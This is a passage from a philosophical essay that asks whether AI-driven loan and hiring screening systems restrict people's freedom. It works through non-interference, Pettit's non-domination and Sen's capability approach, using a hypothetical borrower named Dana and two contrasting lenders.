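Freiman's reply shows that Cohen's argument isn't enough to show that private screening is wrong. Cohen didn't claim that it was. He says that all societies grant some freedoms and withhold others, and he doesn't argue that a society based on money is worse than the alternatives. But Freiman's reply also partly supports Dana. If every way of allocating loans determines who will face interference, a lender's model helps distribute freedom, and it makes sense to ask whether it does so well. Freiman suggests a basic income as one way to protect poor people without abolishing private property.

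Followers of Nozick can avoid this concession by saying that only interference that violates someone's rights reduces freedom. The dealer has a right to keep the car, so stopping Dana would leave her as free as before. But this also implies that a guilty prisoner has lost no freedom if the state had a right to lock him up. Most people would say that he has lost his freedom and deserved to.

### Advice that leaves every option open

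In *Liberal AI*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) proposes using AI as a "choice engine" that respects freedom of choice. It asks people about their circumstances and preferences and recommends an option, but normally leaves them free to choose another. Sunstein draws on Hayek and John Stuart Mill, who defended freedom of choice partly because individuals usually know more about their own lives than officials do. A choice engine could use that knowledge while correcting for missing information and common errors of judgement.

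In an earlier paper, *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) explains why personalisation matters. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people with good self-control than on those who struggle with it. Home energy reports save people money on average, but some people would pay not to receive them. A choice engine could help those who need help and leave the others alone. For example, it might tell a car buyer who focuses on the purchase price that a model costing $800 more would save $8,000 in fuel over ten years. The buyer could still choose the cheaper car.

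Even so, keeping an option formally available may not be enough to preserve freedom. Sunstein describes engines with different degrees of paternalism. A moderately paternalistic engine might ask employees who want a high-fee pension plan whether they are sure, and make them click several times. A highly paternalistic one might forbid the plan or make it "exceedingly difficult" to choose. Sunstein puts a severe obstacle in the same category as a ban. Berlin would have reason to agree, because he thought that a person's freedom depends partly on how easy each option is to take up and how much it matters in their life. An employee who must get through forty screens to choose a pension plan has lost some freedom to choose it, even though it is still available.

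Brendan McCord raises a different objection in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*. He argues that people who always follow good advice will gradually lose the ability to judge for themselves, even if they can ignore the advice at any time. He cites a study in which high-school students with ChatGPT did 48% better on practice work but 17% worse on later exams without it. That is a real warning about learning, but few car buyers need to become good at buying cars. McCord's stronger point is that an engine can't correct someone's biases without a standard for what counts as a bias. For example, someone who prefers a fast car to a cheap one may be making a mistake or may simply like fast cars.

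A choice engine could compare every car loan on the market and identify the best one for Dana, without hiding any of the others. She could then apply to that lender and be rejected by its software. She is formally free to apply to every lender in the country, but she needs an offer, and applying doesn't guarantee one. If the engine had each lender's criteria, it could at least direct her to one that would accept her. If no lender would, the full list wouldn't help her get a loan.

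### When would non-interference theorists object to screening?

Libertarians would object to fraud. Even Nozick's minimal state, which does little more than protect people from violence and theft and enforce contracts, punishes it. Suppose a lender charges Dana $50 to consider her application, but has set its software to reject everyone from her postcode. The lender had no duty to lend to her, but it took her money for a service it never intended to provide. A lender would also be in the wrong if it agreed to lend to her and then backed out because her score had fallen, unless the contract allowed it.

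They would also object if the state were behind the refusal. If a law banned loans to anyone with a score below 600, the state would stop Dana from borrowing even if she found a lender willing to take the risk. Hayek could then object on behalf of both. The same concern applies to choice engines, since Sunstein's proposal includes some that the law requires as well as some that it only allows. A person who needs an engine's approval to choose a pension is no longer just receiving advice. Hayek thought the danger was greatest where the state is the only employer, because it could then use people's need for work to control everything else they did.

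Private monopoly is a harder case. Hayek imagines settlers in an oasis who depend on two springs. One dries up, and the owner of the other can make them do whatever he wants in return for water. Hayek calls this a clear case of coercion, because the settlers can't live without what the owner controls. He also accepts that the manager of a mining town can tyrannise a worker he dislikes, and that employers can use the threat of dismissal to coerce people when unemployment is high. A lender could have similar power if it were the only one in a region where people needed a car to work. It might make borrowers accept a tracking device or forbid them to join a union.

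Not all libertarians accept this exception. An essay from the Mises Institute says Hayek was wrong to treat the owner's refusal to exchange as coercion. Berlin was more willing than either to blame unregulated markets. He says unrestricted laissez-faire led to "brutal violations" of negative liberty, in a passage that another Mises Institute essay quotes to attack.

But Hayek's exception may not help Dana much. Under his definition, a monopolist coerces people only if it wants something from them. If the region's only lender simply refuses her and makes no demands, it hasn't used its power to make her serve its purposes, although she may be worse off than a borrower who has to accept a tracking device. Hayek's remedy would help her more. He thinks the best way to stop a monopolist from gaining coercive power is probably to make it charge everyone the same price and ban it from discriminating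 between customers. Taken literally, that would prevent a monopoly lender from using scores to set interest rates, and probably from using them to refuse people.

The remedy addresses the danger before the monopolist has harmed anyone, which is harder to do under the non-interference standard. If the owner of the spring charges a fair price, he isn't interfering with the settlers, even though they would have to obey him if he changed his mind. Carter and Kramer would say his unused power reduces the settlers' freedom only to the extent that he is likely to use it.

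## When does a screening system dominate the people it scores?

Pettit would say that the settlers in Hayek's oasis are already unfree, because they get water at a fair price only as long as the owner of the spring is willing to sell it. Pettit's view comes from republicanism, a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome. Its standard example is a slave whose kindly master never gives him an order, so he spends his days as he likes. Pettit says the slave is unfree even though no one interferes with him, because he does everything with his master's permission, which the master could withdraw tomorrow.

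### The parts of the definition

Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes Pettit's 1996 definition, under which one party dominates another if it has the capacity to interfere "with impunity and at will" in choices that the other could otherwise make. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, express the same idea in terms of control, so that a person is free in a choice to the extent that nobody else has an uncontrolled ability to interfere in it.

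A capacity is something the stronger party could use, however unlikely it is to do so. Pettit (2026) adds in *Domination and Subordination* that the stronger party must know about the capacity, though the weaker party needn't. Nobody can use at will a power they don't know they have. But a tenant who learns after moving out that the landlord could have evicted her at a day's notice was unfree the whole time she lived there.

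Pettit counts removing, replacing or misrepresenting an option as interference, along with credibly threatening to do so. Interference has to be more or less intentional. In Hamilton's example, if you take a stranger's favourite seat on the Metro without knowing it's her favourite, you upset her plans but do her no injustice.

Pettit is mainly concerned with the "basic liberties", choices that people need in order to flourish in their society and that everyone can exercise at the same time. Lovett and Pettit list speech, association, residence, employment, ownership and exchange. Nobody can have total protection in these choices, so Pettit proposes an "eyeball test" for how much is enough. People have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to each other because of the other's power to interfere. They can pass the test even if others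 could impose trivial penalties on them.

The last part, control, explains why some interference leaves people free. Suppose you give a friend the key to your drinks cabinet and make her promise to return it only on 24 hours' notice. If you ask for it tonight and she refuses, she interferes with you on terms you set. But if she keeps the key for a week because she thinks it will do you good, she dominates you, according to Pettit's theory as Simpson (2017) sets it out in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*.

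Some republicans say the person affected must do the controlling, directly or indirectly, while others accept legal limits or control by people who take that person's side. Dana will never control a bank's model directly, so on the first view she would need indirect control, through something like her vote.

### Flattering the doorkeeper

Pettit's best-known argument for this definition, from *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), starts from an argument of Berlin's. Berlin rejected the idea that people are free if they can do whatever they want, because a prisoner could then become free by learning to want to stay in his cell. He concluded that freedom depends on how many doors are open, including doors a person doesn't want to go through.

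Pettit thinks Berlin should have gone further. In his example, all the doors are open, but a doorkeeper can shut any of them when he likes. If he is in a bad mood, you could flatter him into leaving them open. If open doors were enough for freedom, flattery would make you free, which Pettit finds as absurd as saying that a contented prisoner is free. He concludes that a free person needs open doors and "no doorkeeper who can close a door" at little or no loss to himself.

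People who face screening software do something similar when they rewrite a CV to include words they think will raise their score. If Dana guesses the right words, she may get an interview, but she still depends on whoever chose them. Her position would be different if she got a loan by paying her debts on time under a rule the lender had to follow. She would still have adapted her behaviour, but to a condition she could meet without pleasing anyone.

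### Is the power to refuse a power to interfere?

The definition of domination depends on interference, and most non-interference theorists would deny that the lender interfered with Dana. Pettit's own texts support both views on whether she was interfered with. Lovett and Pettit say that when an employee defers to someone with the deciding vote on their pay rise, the reason for deference doesn't come from a power to interfere. A new loan looks a lot like a pay rise, because the lender can only give or withhold a benefit Dana doesn't yet have.

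Pettit says that life-savers would dominate beachgoers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, and he counts acquiring material resources and entering contracts among the likely basic liberties. A lender with no competitors decides who in its area can borrow, much as the life-savers decide who can swim. The analogy is imperfect because the lender owns its money, whereas the life-savers don't own the sea. But Pettit would object to the lender's unchecked power to decide, and that power could be limited without giving anyone a right to a loan.

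A screening system more clearly dominates people when they already have something to lose. A lender that can raise the rate on an existing loan whenever its software produces a new score has the power to replace the borrower's option with a worse one. An employer that can dismiss staff because of a score has the same kind of power, as does a benefits office that can stop a family's payments. By contrast, one lender among forty has hardly any such power when it turns down a new customer, and if Dana can easily apply to the other thirty-nine, republicans have little to object to.

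### Two lenders that refuse the same people

Suppose Alder and Birch are each the only lender in their town. Each uses software to screen 1,000 applications a year and refuses 50 because of poor repayment records. If they swapped towns for a year, each would refuse the same people the other would have refused.

Alder's owner can change the model or the threshold at any time and doesn't have to give reasons. Birch has to follow published criteria that can't be changed without a regulator's approval, and anyone it refuses can appeal to an outside panel that can reverse the decision.

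The non-manipulation standard gives no reason to prefer either lender, because neither steers anyone's choices. Berlin, Hayek and Nozick would mostly say that neither interferes with the people it turns away, though Hayek might want to restrict Alder as a monopoly. Carter and Kramer would see a difference only if Alder were more likely to close off people's options in future. Under the capability standard, the two towns are much the same as long as the same people get loans and can do the same things with them.

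Only non-domination clearly separates the two lenders, and the difference affects all 1,000 applicants, including the 950 who get their loans. A shopkeeper who will need to borrow from Alder again next year has a reason to laugh at the owner's jokes and keep quiet about the owner's plan to build on the playing field, while Birch's customers can object freely.

Publishing the criteria would not be enough to make Alder like Birch. If the owner could rewrite them overnight, his customers would be in the position of a slave whose master has posted the house rules. An appeal to a complaints desk that reports to the owner would also leave his power intact.

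The 50 people whom Birch refuses are no better able to buy a car than the 50 whom Alder refuses. Pettit thinks the state may have to give people resources as well as protection, so that they can exercise their basic liberties and nobody can exploit their need. A republican could therefore approve of how Birch makes decisions and still think the town owes its rejected applicants some help.

### A test for screening systems

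Pettit's definition can be turned into four questions about any screening system.

Simpson describes a "Can Do" test for who holds power over someone, which the philosopher Niko Kolodny proposed without endorsing it. A party passes if, once it decided to interfere with that person, the interference would happen while everyone else's intentions stayed the same. An employer that uses hiring software passes easily, since it can raise the threshold, *t*, until Dana falls below it. Whether the vendor passes depends on how the employer uses the scores. If the employer automatically rejects every low scorer, the vendor could shut Dana out by changing the model, *f*. If a recruiter reads all the applications and often short-lists people with low scores, as some of pymetrics's clients apparently did, the vendor needs the recruiter's cooperation and has much less power of its own.

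A screening system has more power over people when it is harder to leave. Suppose Dana has a loan that the lender can reprice at will, and moving it elsewhere would cost her $400 in fees and time. The lender can then charge her up to about $400 extra before she has a financial reason to leave. If moving cost $4,000, it could charge ten times as much. A low moving cost protects her less if every other lender can also reprice at will, because she would face the same power wherever she went. A driver whom police software has flagged can't switch to another police force at all.

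**Can the person contest the decision?** An appeal must be able to change the result, and someone the decision-maker doesn't control must hear it. Legal rights to an explanation and an appeal can help, depending on what a successful appeal gets the person. People can also contest decisions together, for instance through a union, which may work better when each person has lost too little to make an individual appeal worthwhile.

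**Who controls the rules?** An appeal usually tests whether the lender applied its rules correctly. Dana could win by showing that the lender had confused her with someone else, but not by arguing that the model should predict something other than loan default. If the lender alone decides what the model predicts, which data it uses and where the threshold lies, even a perfect appeals process will only ensure that the lender applies those decisions accurately.

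These questions don't produce a single score, and domination is a matter of degree. But on Pettit's terms, it would be hard to defend a system that people can't easily leave, that allows no outside appeal, and whose rules one company can change by itself, even if the system's decisions had all been sensible so far.

### Who dominates when nobody intends the result?

*Freedom in the Digital Age* (Maas, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, applies Pettit's theory to AI in "core sectors" such as healthcare, the courts and public administration. It divides the people involved into "shapers", who develop and deploy a system, and the "affected". The affected depend on the system's output to get what they need, and that output depends on the shapers' choices, such as which definition of fairness to use and what error rate to accept. The affected therefore depend on the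 shapers, even if the two never meet.

Maas gives three reasons why this power goes uncontrolled. Those who shape the systems make the decisions. The systems are often opaque, so it is hard to hold anybody to account for a particular result. And wider social and economic structures strengthen the shapers while weakening other people's ability to challenge them. These systems are also harder to avoid than social media, because a person can live without Facebook, at some inconvenience, but can't take part in a modern society without dealing with its hospitals and public offices.

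One of Maas's examples is a Dutch system for detecting fraud among people who applied for childcare benefits, which critics said discriminated indirectly against people from a particular ethnic group. Much research on AI ethics concentrates on the people such systems harm. Maas supports that work but argues that parents whom the system never flagged had also lost freedom, just as a slave with a kind master is no less a slave. This follows from the theory, but the flagged parents were still much worse off. Maas's claim that everyone in a digital society is at risk of domination needs some qualification, because courts and elections give citizens some control over a benefits office, though less when judges can't find out how the software reached its results.

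Grouping developers and deployers together as shapers makes it harder to say which of them is responsible. Suppose a hiring model has learned to give lower scores to people who took a year off to care for a parent, and neither the vendor nor the employer has noticed. On Pettit's account, nobody has knowingly interfered with these carers. But the vendor knows it can change the model, and the employer knows it can change the score threshold. Either may therefore dominate all the applicants, including the carers, and this power does not depend on the unnoticed pattern. Companies can dominate people because, like other organised groups on Pettit's account, they can form plans and carry them out.

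The unnoticed pattern still needs fixing, and republican theorists discuss such patterns in terms of social structures. Lovett and Pettit say that social structures dominate people only "in a derived sense", by making it easier for particular people or groups to dominate them. In the 19th century, employers who refused to hire women made women more dependent on marriage, which increased husbands' power. Those employers shared responsibility for the domination, even if they never thought about marriage. Employers who check applicants' credit records may increase lenders' power in a similar way.

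Pettit adds that people can have a complaint even when there is no offender. They can address it to a bystander who could fix the problem, usually the state. The carers could reasonably demand a law requiring vendors to test their models for such patterns, without having to show that anyone meant them harm. Pettit thinks searching for culprits can distract people from rebuilding institutions. That is sensible advice for the carers, though they could fairly blame a vendor that had been told about the pattern and did nothing.

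Hamilton goes further than Pettit and claims that algorithms themselves have the capacity to interfere with impunity and at will. In one of his examples, a man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser because he fears that targeted adverts will appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master to avoid punishment. The comparison is strained because, as Hamilton admits, the stakes are low, and a spoiled surprise is probably the kind of trivial penalty that Pettit's eyeball test allows. The teenager in another of his examples, who changes how she treats her friends to move up Snapchat's friend rankings, has more at stake.

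Hamilton's more useful point is that control should come from supranational institutions like the European Union. He argues that national governments struggle to hold multinational technology companies to account, partly because the companies innovate faster than legislators can respond. His argument applies better to a software vendor that serves employers in many countries than to a lender, which usually needs a licence from the country where it lends. Hamilton also wants companies to explain their recommendations and let users override them. Dana would welcome an explanation, but a lender is unlikely to let her override her own score.

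Maas also thinks that adding explanations to a system isn't enough. Many AI developers now invite the public to help design their systems, but Maas objects that the public takes part only as long as the developers want it to, which leaves the developers' power uncontrolled. Maas's alternative, "design for non-domination", would give people a secure role in decisions, make it possible to trace who made them, and consider different forms of ownership. It would also mean questioning the assumption that companies are free to release whatever they invent, which Maas acknowledges is controversial.

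### Could software reduce domination?

Human officials can dominate people too. A housing officer with wide discretion can move a rude applicant down the list, and applicants know this. Software that records only income, family size and time on the list can't punish rudeness. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that governments can make people freer and more equal by using automated systems to remove the need for official discretion. They see this as a more complete form of the rule of law.

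Hamilton summarises their three reasons. Algorithms have no will, so they can't dominate anyone. They apply laws and policies without leaving officials room to decide. And they aren't affected by hunger, pride or a bad mood.

The second reason is the strongest, at least for the person in the waiting room. The first is weaker than it seems, because the people who choose the rules do have wills. If a bank replaces 300 branch managers with one model, its customers no longer have to please their local manager, but the head of credit risk can now change the terms for all of them at once. The replacement could still be an improvement, but only if a regulator supervises the model, which is easier than supervising 300 managers.

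Sparks and Jayaram accept much of this. They say a bank's lending algorithm should not "simply transmit the will of its creators", and that citizens need equal influence over the bank's officials so that customers can challenge decisions. More generally, they want automated systems to be introduced by the people's representatives, and citizens to be able to appeal to a person or another automated system. Hamilton therefore regards their argument as compatible with his own. Their conditions would rule out Alder but not Birch, and most private lenders today fall between the two.

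### Does only the probability of interference matter?

Carter and Kramer think a good theory of non-interference already explains what is wrong with domination. Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, applies their point about combinations of actions to people in someone else's power. The shopkeeper can oppose Alder's building plan or renew his loan, but he can't do both if the owner bears grudges. He has therefore lost some freedom in the ordinary sense, even though the owner hasn't done anything yet. Anyone who has to flatter a doorkeeper loses freedom in the same way, because they can't both go through the door and speak their mind.

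This reply covers most real cases of domination, which leaves the disagreement about people who are safe whatever they say. A little arithmetic shows what is at issue. The chance that a lender will interfere with a borrower is the chance that it wants to, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it wants to:

P(interference) = P(wants to) × P(succeeds, if it wants to)

Suppose Alder's owner is good-natured and has only a 1% chance of turning against a given borrower, but nothing would stop him if he did. The borrower's overall risk is 1% × 100%, or 1%. Birch's managers are greedier and have a 20% chance of wanting to squeeze the borrower, but the rules defeat 95% of their attempts, so the overall risk is 20% × 5%, which is also 1%. Carter and Kramer would say the two borrowers are equally free if the harm would be the same. Pettit would say that Birch's borrower is freer, because protection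 should hold up when the powerful turn hostile, however unlikely that is. Lovett and Pettit do care about probability, but mainly about the chance that an attempt would succeed.

Pettit thinks the second number matters by itself because being in someone's power gives people a reason for complaint in addition to the risk of harm. The doorkeeper example is unlikely to persuade readers who don't share that intuition, since a prisoner who talks a guard into unlocking his cell does seem freer than before. But there is also a practical reason to look at the second number. A regulator can check whether the appeals panel works, whereas the owner's good nature is hard to measure and could disappear when he sells the business. Someone who cares only about the total could accept that reason and support most of the same rules as Pettit.

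### What if everyone could gang up?

Simpson argues that nobody can ever be free in Pettit's sense. He imagines a slave with three kind masters. Any two of them could overpower him together, but none could alone. The slave is safe only because they choose not to combine, and Pettit says that other people's goodwill is not enough for freedom. But everyone is in this position, because enough of our neighbours acting together could overpower any of us. The state can protect us from them, but Pettit says the people must be able to resist the state, and a people strong enough to do that could also overpower any individual.

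To show that the problem isn't only about slaves, Simpson describes a Dalit, a member of the caste once called "untouchable", who draws water from a village well that higher castes also use. Villagers might once have lynched him for it, but they have all since sincerely rejected the caste system, and he pumps water without worrying. Only their convictions protect him, so by Pettit's reasoning he would still be dominated. Simpson takes this to suggest that people's freedom must depend partly on their fellow citizens' virtue.

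Lovett and Pettit reply that a group has the power to interfere only if its members could act together as things stand. Each member must be able to recognise that the others also want to interfere, and they need an obvious plan. Two strangers who would both like to attack a jogger don't dominate her if neither knows about the other. But white customers in a café in the segregated American South dominated a Black customer if they all knew that they would back whoever told him to leave.

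The reply works well for screening. Two hundred employers could in theory agree never to hire Dana, but they don't dominate her, because they have no way to find out that they all want to. A shared blacklist would change that, because one employer could add her name and rely on the others not to hire her. A vendor whose scores they all followed could dominate her without any agreement among them.

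Lovett and Pettit concede that a group might be close enough to forming a plan that it would be rational to fear it, even though it doesn't yet dominate anyone. The person who is afraid may see little difference. Simpson is also right that rules ultimately depend on people. Birch's appeals panel protects customers only while its members do their job and somebody would object if they stopped.

### Is the real complaint about inferiority?

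Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* criticizes Kolodny's 2023 book on social hierarchy. Kolodny thinks republicans have misdescribed what is wrong with slavery. He says people object to being set beneath another person, which can happen when the other person has power over them, has more power over third parties, or receives more respect for no good reason. Such inequalities matter less when they are brief, limited in scope or easy to escape.

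A bank clerk who has no say over loans may still sneer at poor applicants. The clerk can't interfere with anyone's options, yet the applicants have a complaint that Kolodny's view explains and Pettit's doesn't. If the bank replaced the clerk with an online form, Kolodny could count that as progress even if the bank's power over borrowers stayed the same.

Kolodny's view fits less well when people don't know who is scoring them. He holds that only individual human beings can be someone's superiors, so Dana can't be inferior to a software company. She might be inferior to the executives who run it, since he says something similar about the officials behind a state. But on Pettit's reading, inferiority also requires a genuine relationship in which the weaker person registers the other's power, and Dana has never heard of the executives. Under a theory of domination, they could dominate her without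 her knowing about them.

Pettit's main reply uses Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which Torvald has legal power over his wife, Nora. If inferiority were the only problem, Pettit argues, either of them could solve it without any change in the law. Torvald could be entirely well disposed towards Nora and refuse to use his position, or Nora could refuse to submit. Nora would even be partly to blame if she went on feeling afraid. This may make Kolodny's position sound more complacent than it is, since he does want laws against such inequalities. But the argument has some force against companies that answer worries about their screening software by promising to use it considerately. Even if Alder's owner kept that promise for years, his customers would still depend on him to go on keeping it.

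## What does a screening system do to people's real capabilities?

Birch treats its applicants better than Alder does, but each lender still turns down 50 people a year, and those people still have to get to work. The capability standard concerns whether they can. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed it because he thought other ways of judging how well people are doing were based on the wrong things, usually their possessions or their feelings.

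### From a bicycle to a life

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) uses a bicycle to explain Sen's terms. The bicycle is a resource, something a person can use, such as goods, money or a public service. How useful it is depends on conversion factors, which can be personal (whether the owner learned to ride), social (whether local custom lets women cycle) or environmental (the state of the roads). Getting around is a functioning, something a person actually does or is, like being well fed or having a job. A person's capability set is all the combinations of functionings open to them, including the one they live out.

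It matters that the capability set contains combinations of opportunities. A poor single parent may be able to take a job with a long commute or look after her children properly, but not both. Checking each opportunity separately would miss her problem. Carter and Kramer made a similar point about freedom, but they usually count only obstacles that other people create, whereas Sen also counts illness, distance and bad weather.

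Sen wrote the idea as a formula, which London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, adapt for AI. In their notation, a person's capability set, *Q*, is:

Q = { b : b = f(x; c) for some f in F and some x in X }

The letters *f* and *x* have different meanings here than in a scoring model. Here, *x* is a bundle of resources, and *X* contains every bundle the person could get, for example by buying or borrowing. The letter *c* stands for personal characteristics, such as eyesight or being able to drive. The letter *f* stands for a way of using resources, *F* contains all the ways available to the person, and *b* is the list of functionings that results. *Q* contains every *b* the person could reach by choosing a bundle from *X* and a way of using it from *F*. People choose *f* and *x*, but they cannot change *c* at the moment of choice. London and Heidari add *s*, for social conditions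 such as roads and dress codes, so that *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*).

If Dana can't borrow elsewhere, the lender's refusal keeps every bundle with a car out of *X*, and so every life that needs a car out of *Q*. The formula also applies to the 55-year-old who never saw the job advert. London and Heidari count information about vacancies as a resource, so she has a smaller *X* than someone who saw the advert.

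### One loan offer, two borrowers

Suppose a lender offers Dana and her neighbour Priya the same loan of $10,000 over five years at 9%, which costs about $208 a month. They have the same income and savings, and both live eight miles from town with no bus. With a $10,000 car, Dana could work night shifts at the hospital or take an evening course. Priya uses a wheelchair, and the cheapest car with a ramp and hand controls costs $25,000. The loan adds a great deal to Dana's capability set and almost nothing to Priya's, even though an auditor comparing the two offers would find identical treatment.

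A refusal also harms some people more than others. A man who lives above a tram stop might lose only weekend trips, while Dana might lose her job. At 24% the same loan would cost about $288 a month, and whether the extra $80 matters depends on what else the borrower has to pay for. If she needs that money for after-school care, she can't afford both the care and the car.

The best remedy may not involve the lender. London and Heidari say it is always an ethical question whether to help someone by adding to their resources, improving their abilities or changing the society around them. For example, a bus with a ramp would help Priya more than a better credit score would.

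Sen's formula doesn't say which functionings matter or how much is enough, but the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's version does. She lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She argues that governments should guarantee every citizen a minimum of each, and that a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. If Dana has no way to reach a doctor without a car, she may be below the minimum for bodily health, even if there are many parks within walking distance. Her claim would be against the government, though, not necessarily against the lender. Nussbaum leaves open what justice requires once everyone has reached the minimums.

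### Three warehouse jobs, or one and a nursing place

It would be much simpler to count Dana's options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms has to do exactly that. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, sets them out:

1. Any two sets with only one option each give equal freedom, since neither offers a choice.
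2. Two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change which gives more freedom.

Together with the assumption that rankings are consistent (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C), these axioms imply that one set gives more freedom than another if and only if it contains more options.

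Suppose one town would offer Dana three near-identical warehouse jobs, W1, W2 and W3, and another would offer her W1 and a place to train as a nurse, N. The axioms rank the towns as follows:

- By axiom 1, {W2} and {N} give equal freedom.
- Adding W1 to both changes nothing, by axiom 3, so {W1, W2} and {W1, N} give equal freedom.
- By axiom 2, {W2, W3} gives more freedom than {W2}. Adding W1 to both, {W1, W2, W3} gives more than {W1, W2}.
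- So {W1, W2, W3} gives more freedom than {W1, N}.

Most people would say the opposite, and Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the counting principle "naive". Foster shows that axiom 1 is the main source of the problem by weakening the other two axioms. If the only requirement is that a second option not reduce freedom, the only other ranking allowed is one in which every set gives equal freedom. If the ranking must still hold after an option is added, but not after one is removed, it can also count options up to some limit and ignore the rest. None of these rankings can distinguish nursing from warehouse work, because under axiom 1 being offered only one is as good as being offered only the other.

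Sen had similar doubts about counting options. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* contrasts the option to buy a tenth brand of washing powder with the option to vote. Other measures that count possibilities have the same problem, including empowerment, which AI researchers use to measure how many distinct outcomes an agent can bring about.

An alternative is to judge a set by the value of its best option. If Dana prefers nursing, {W1, N} then ranks above the three warehouse jobs. But {N} ranks equal to {W1, N}, so by this measure Dana would be no less free if an official assigned her to nursing and closed every other job to her.

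Foster also describes ways to combine quantity with quality. One is to count the options in a set, count the options inside or outside the set that its best member equals or beats, and average the two numbers. If these four jobs are the only ones, the three warehouse jobs score (3 + 3) / 2 = 3 and the mixed pair scores (2 + 4) / 2 = 3. The tie is specific to this example, but giving more weight to either quantity or quality would break it, so somebody would have to defend the choice of weights.

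Another approach measures diversity, or how different the options are from each other. It ranks the mixed pair higher, but it would rank a pair made up of a warehouse job and a prison term higher still.

The most promising approach for Dana allows for the fact that she may not know what she will want. One set of options gives at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference she might turn out to have. Suppose she could end up preferring either nursing or warehouse work. A nursing place and a warehouse job together give her more freedom than three warehouse jobs, because the pair is better if she prefers nursing and no worse if she prefers the warehouse. The pair also gives her more freedom than the nursing place alone, because she might prefer the warehouse. This method counts variety as added freedom only when she might have a use for it.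 However, somebody has to decide which preferences she might have, and often the method will not rank either of two sets above the other.

### Should people have enough options or the best ones?

Wall gives further reasons not to assume that more options are better. Some options are so enticing that they draw people away from their own plans. An app that offers Dana instant credit every time she is short of money might be one. People also need to be able to give up options, as they do when they marry or commit to a long training course. The value of an option also depends partly on the person's history. Wall calls an option "vital" if someone needs it to go on living the life they have chosen. For a man who has built his life around a family farm, being able to keep farming is vital. If Dana had already finished two years of nursing school, a place in the third year would be vital to her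 in a way that it isn't to other applicants.

Raz asked whether people have an adequate range of options. Wall thinks this standard is too low. He imagines that Henry already has an adequate range, but we could give him one more option that would interest him. If we care about Henry's autonomy, we have a reason to add it, but a standard that requires only an adequate range can't explain why. Wall therefore thinks we should ask how close a person's options come to the set that would be best for their autonomy over their whole life.

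This doesn't give Dana a right to the best possible options. Wall distinguishes having an interest in an option from having a claim to it, which requires an interest strong enough to justify imposing duties on others. Society may reasonably decide that keeping the farmer in business costs too much. Wall argues that it should then admit that some people lack the options they need to be autonomous, rather than redefine "adequate" until everybody has enough. Likewise, the lender could owe Dana nothing and still have left her with less control over her life. Describing the refusal this way is more honest, but a regulator would find it hard to enforce an optimum that differs for every applicant. Minimum levels like Nussbaum's are easier to turn into rules.

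Wall also thinks the source of a lost option matters less than most philosophers suppose. A pandemic and a government ban can cancel the same holiday. He thinks wrongful interference does some extra damage, mainly when it comes from somebody close, such as a spouse or an employer, because it spoils a relationship that affects the person's other options. When an impersonal government wrongly restricts options, he calls the extra damage "vanishingly small". A refusal by a distant lender's software is about as impersonal, so on this view Dana should care about it much as she would about losing her only bus route. Pettit would disagree, because the lender can change its threshold whenever it likes, while no company can decide to bring back a flooded road.

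### When does AI help people, and when does it wrong them?

London and Heidari combine Sen's formula with Nussbaum's minimums and the person's own values. From the lives in *Q*, they pick out *Q\**, the lives that keep the person above every minimum, and *M*, the lives that no available alternative beats by the person's own considered values. These values can have several dimensions, such as career and family, so one life beats another only if it is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one.

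AI systems, and the people who use them, must then meet two conditions. If a person starts with at least one life in *Q\**, nobody may leave them without any. For every life in *M*, the person must still have an option they consider at least as good.

Helping people takes more than adding options. A smart speaker lets someone play music without picking up a phone, but for most users that benefit is trivial. London and Heidari reserve the word "assistance" for AI that improves people's access to basic capabilities or to the lives they most value, such as by building a website for a shopkeeper who can't afford a programmer.

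The model also gives definitions of several wrongs:

- Coercion means using force or threats to make someone choose from a restricted set of options, without having a right to restrict them. A website that controls access to most job vacancies could coerce applicants by threatening to lock them out unless they hand over private data.
- Paternalism means restricting someone's choices for their own good. It is justified only if you know what the person would choose by their own values, they are missing some relevant fact, you have no way to tell them in time, and the burden on them is proportionate. A friend who drags you off the wrong train as the doors close meets all four conditions.
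- Domination means having enough power over someone's information or circumstances to get them to do what you want, regardless of what they value.

Suppose Dana's lender says that it turned her down to save her from debt. That would be unjustified paternalism, because the lender could have told her the risk instead. If it turned her down to save itself from a loss, it wasn't being paternalistic. It didn't coerce or dominate her on London and Heidari's definitions either, because it wasn't trying to get her to do anything. Their definition of domination is also narrower in practice than Pettit's, because they describe dominators as using their power to make others serve their goals. That doesn't describe Alder's owner well if he is easy-going and asks his customers for nothing.

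The two conditions might still rule out the refusal, since London and Heidari say their model covers job seekers whose applications are filtered out by software, even if they don't know it. But the conditions compare a person's options before and after. If the lender would never have accepted someone with Dana's record, the loan was never open to her, so she has lost nothing. If a branch manager would have lent to her last year, and the lender has since replaced the manager with software, her options have shrunk. The model is therefore more useful for judging the decision to introduce a screening system than for judging a single refusal.

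The second condition also seems too strict for hiring. Suppose Dana's ideal life depends on one particular job that is open to her, and the employer gives it to a better-qualified nurse. If nothing else would be as good for Dana, the employer has wronged her by this condition. But there is only one job, and the other nurse may have built her plans around it too. London and Heidari leave such competing claims to a theory of justice. Without one, their model suits an AI assistant with one user better than a system that has to choose between applicants.

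### Learning to want less

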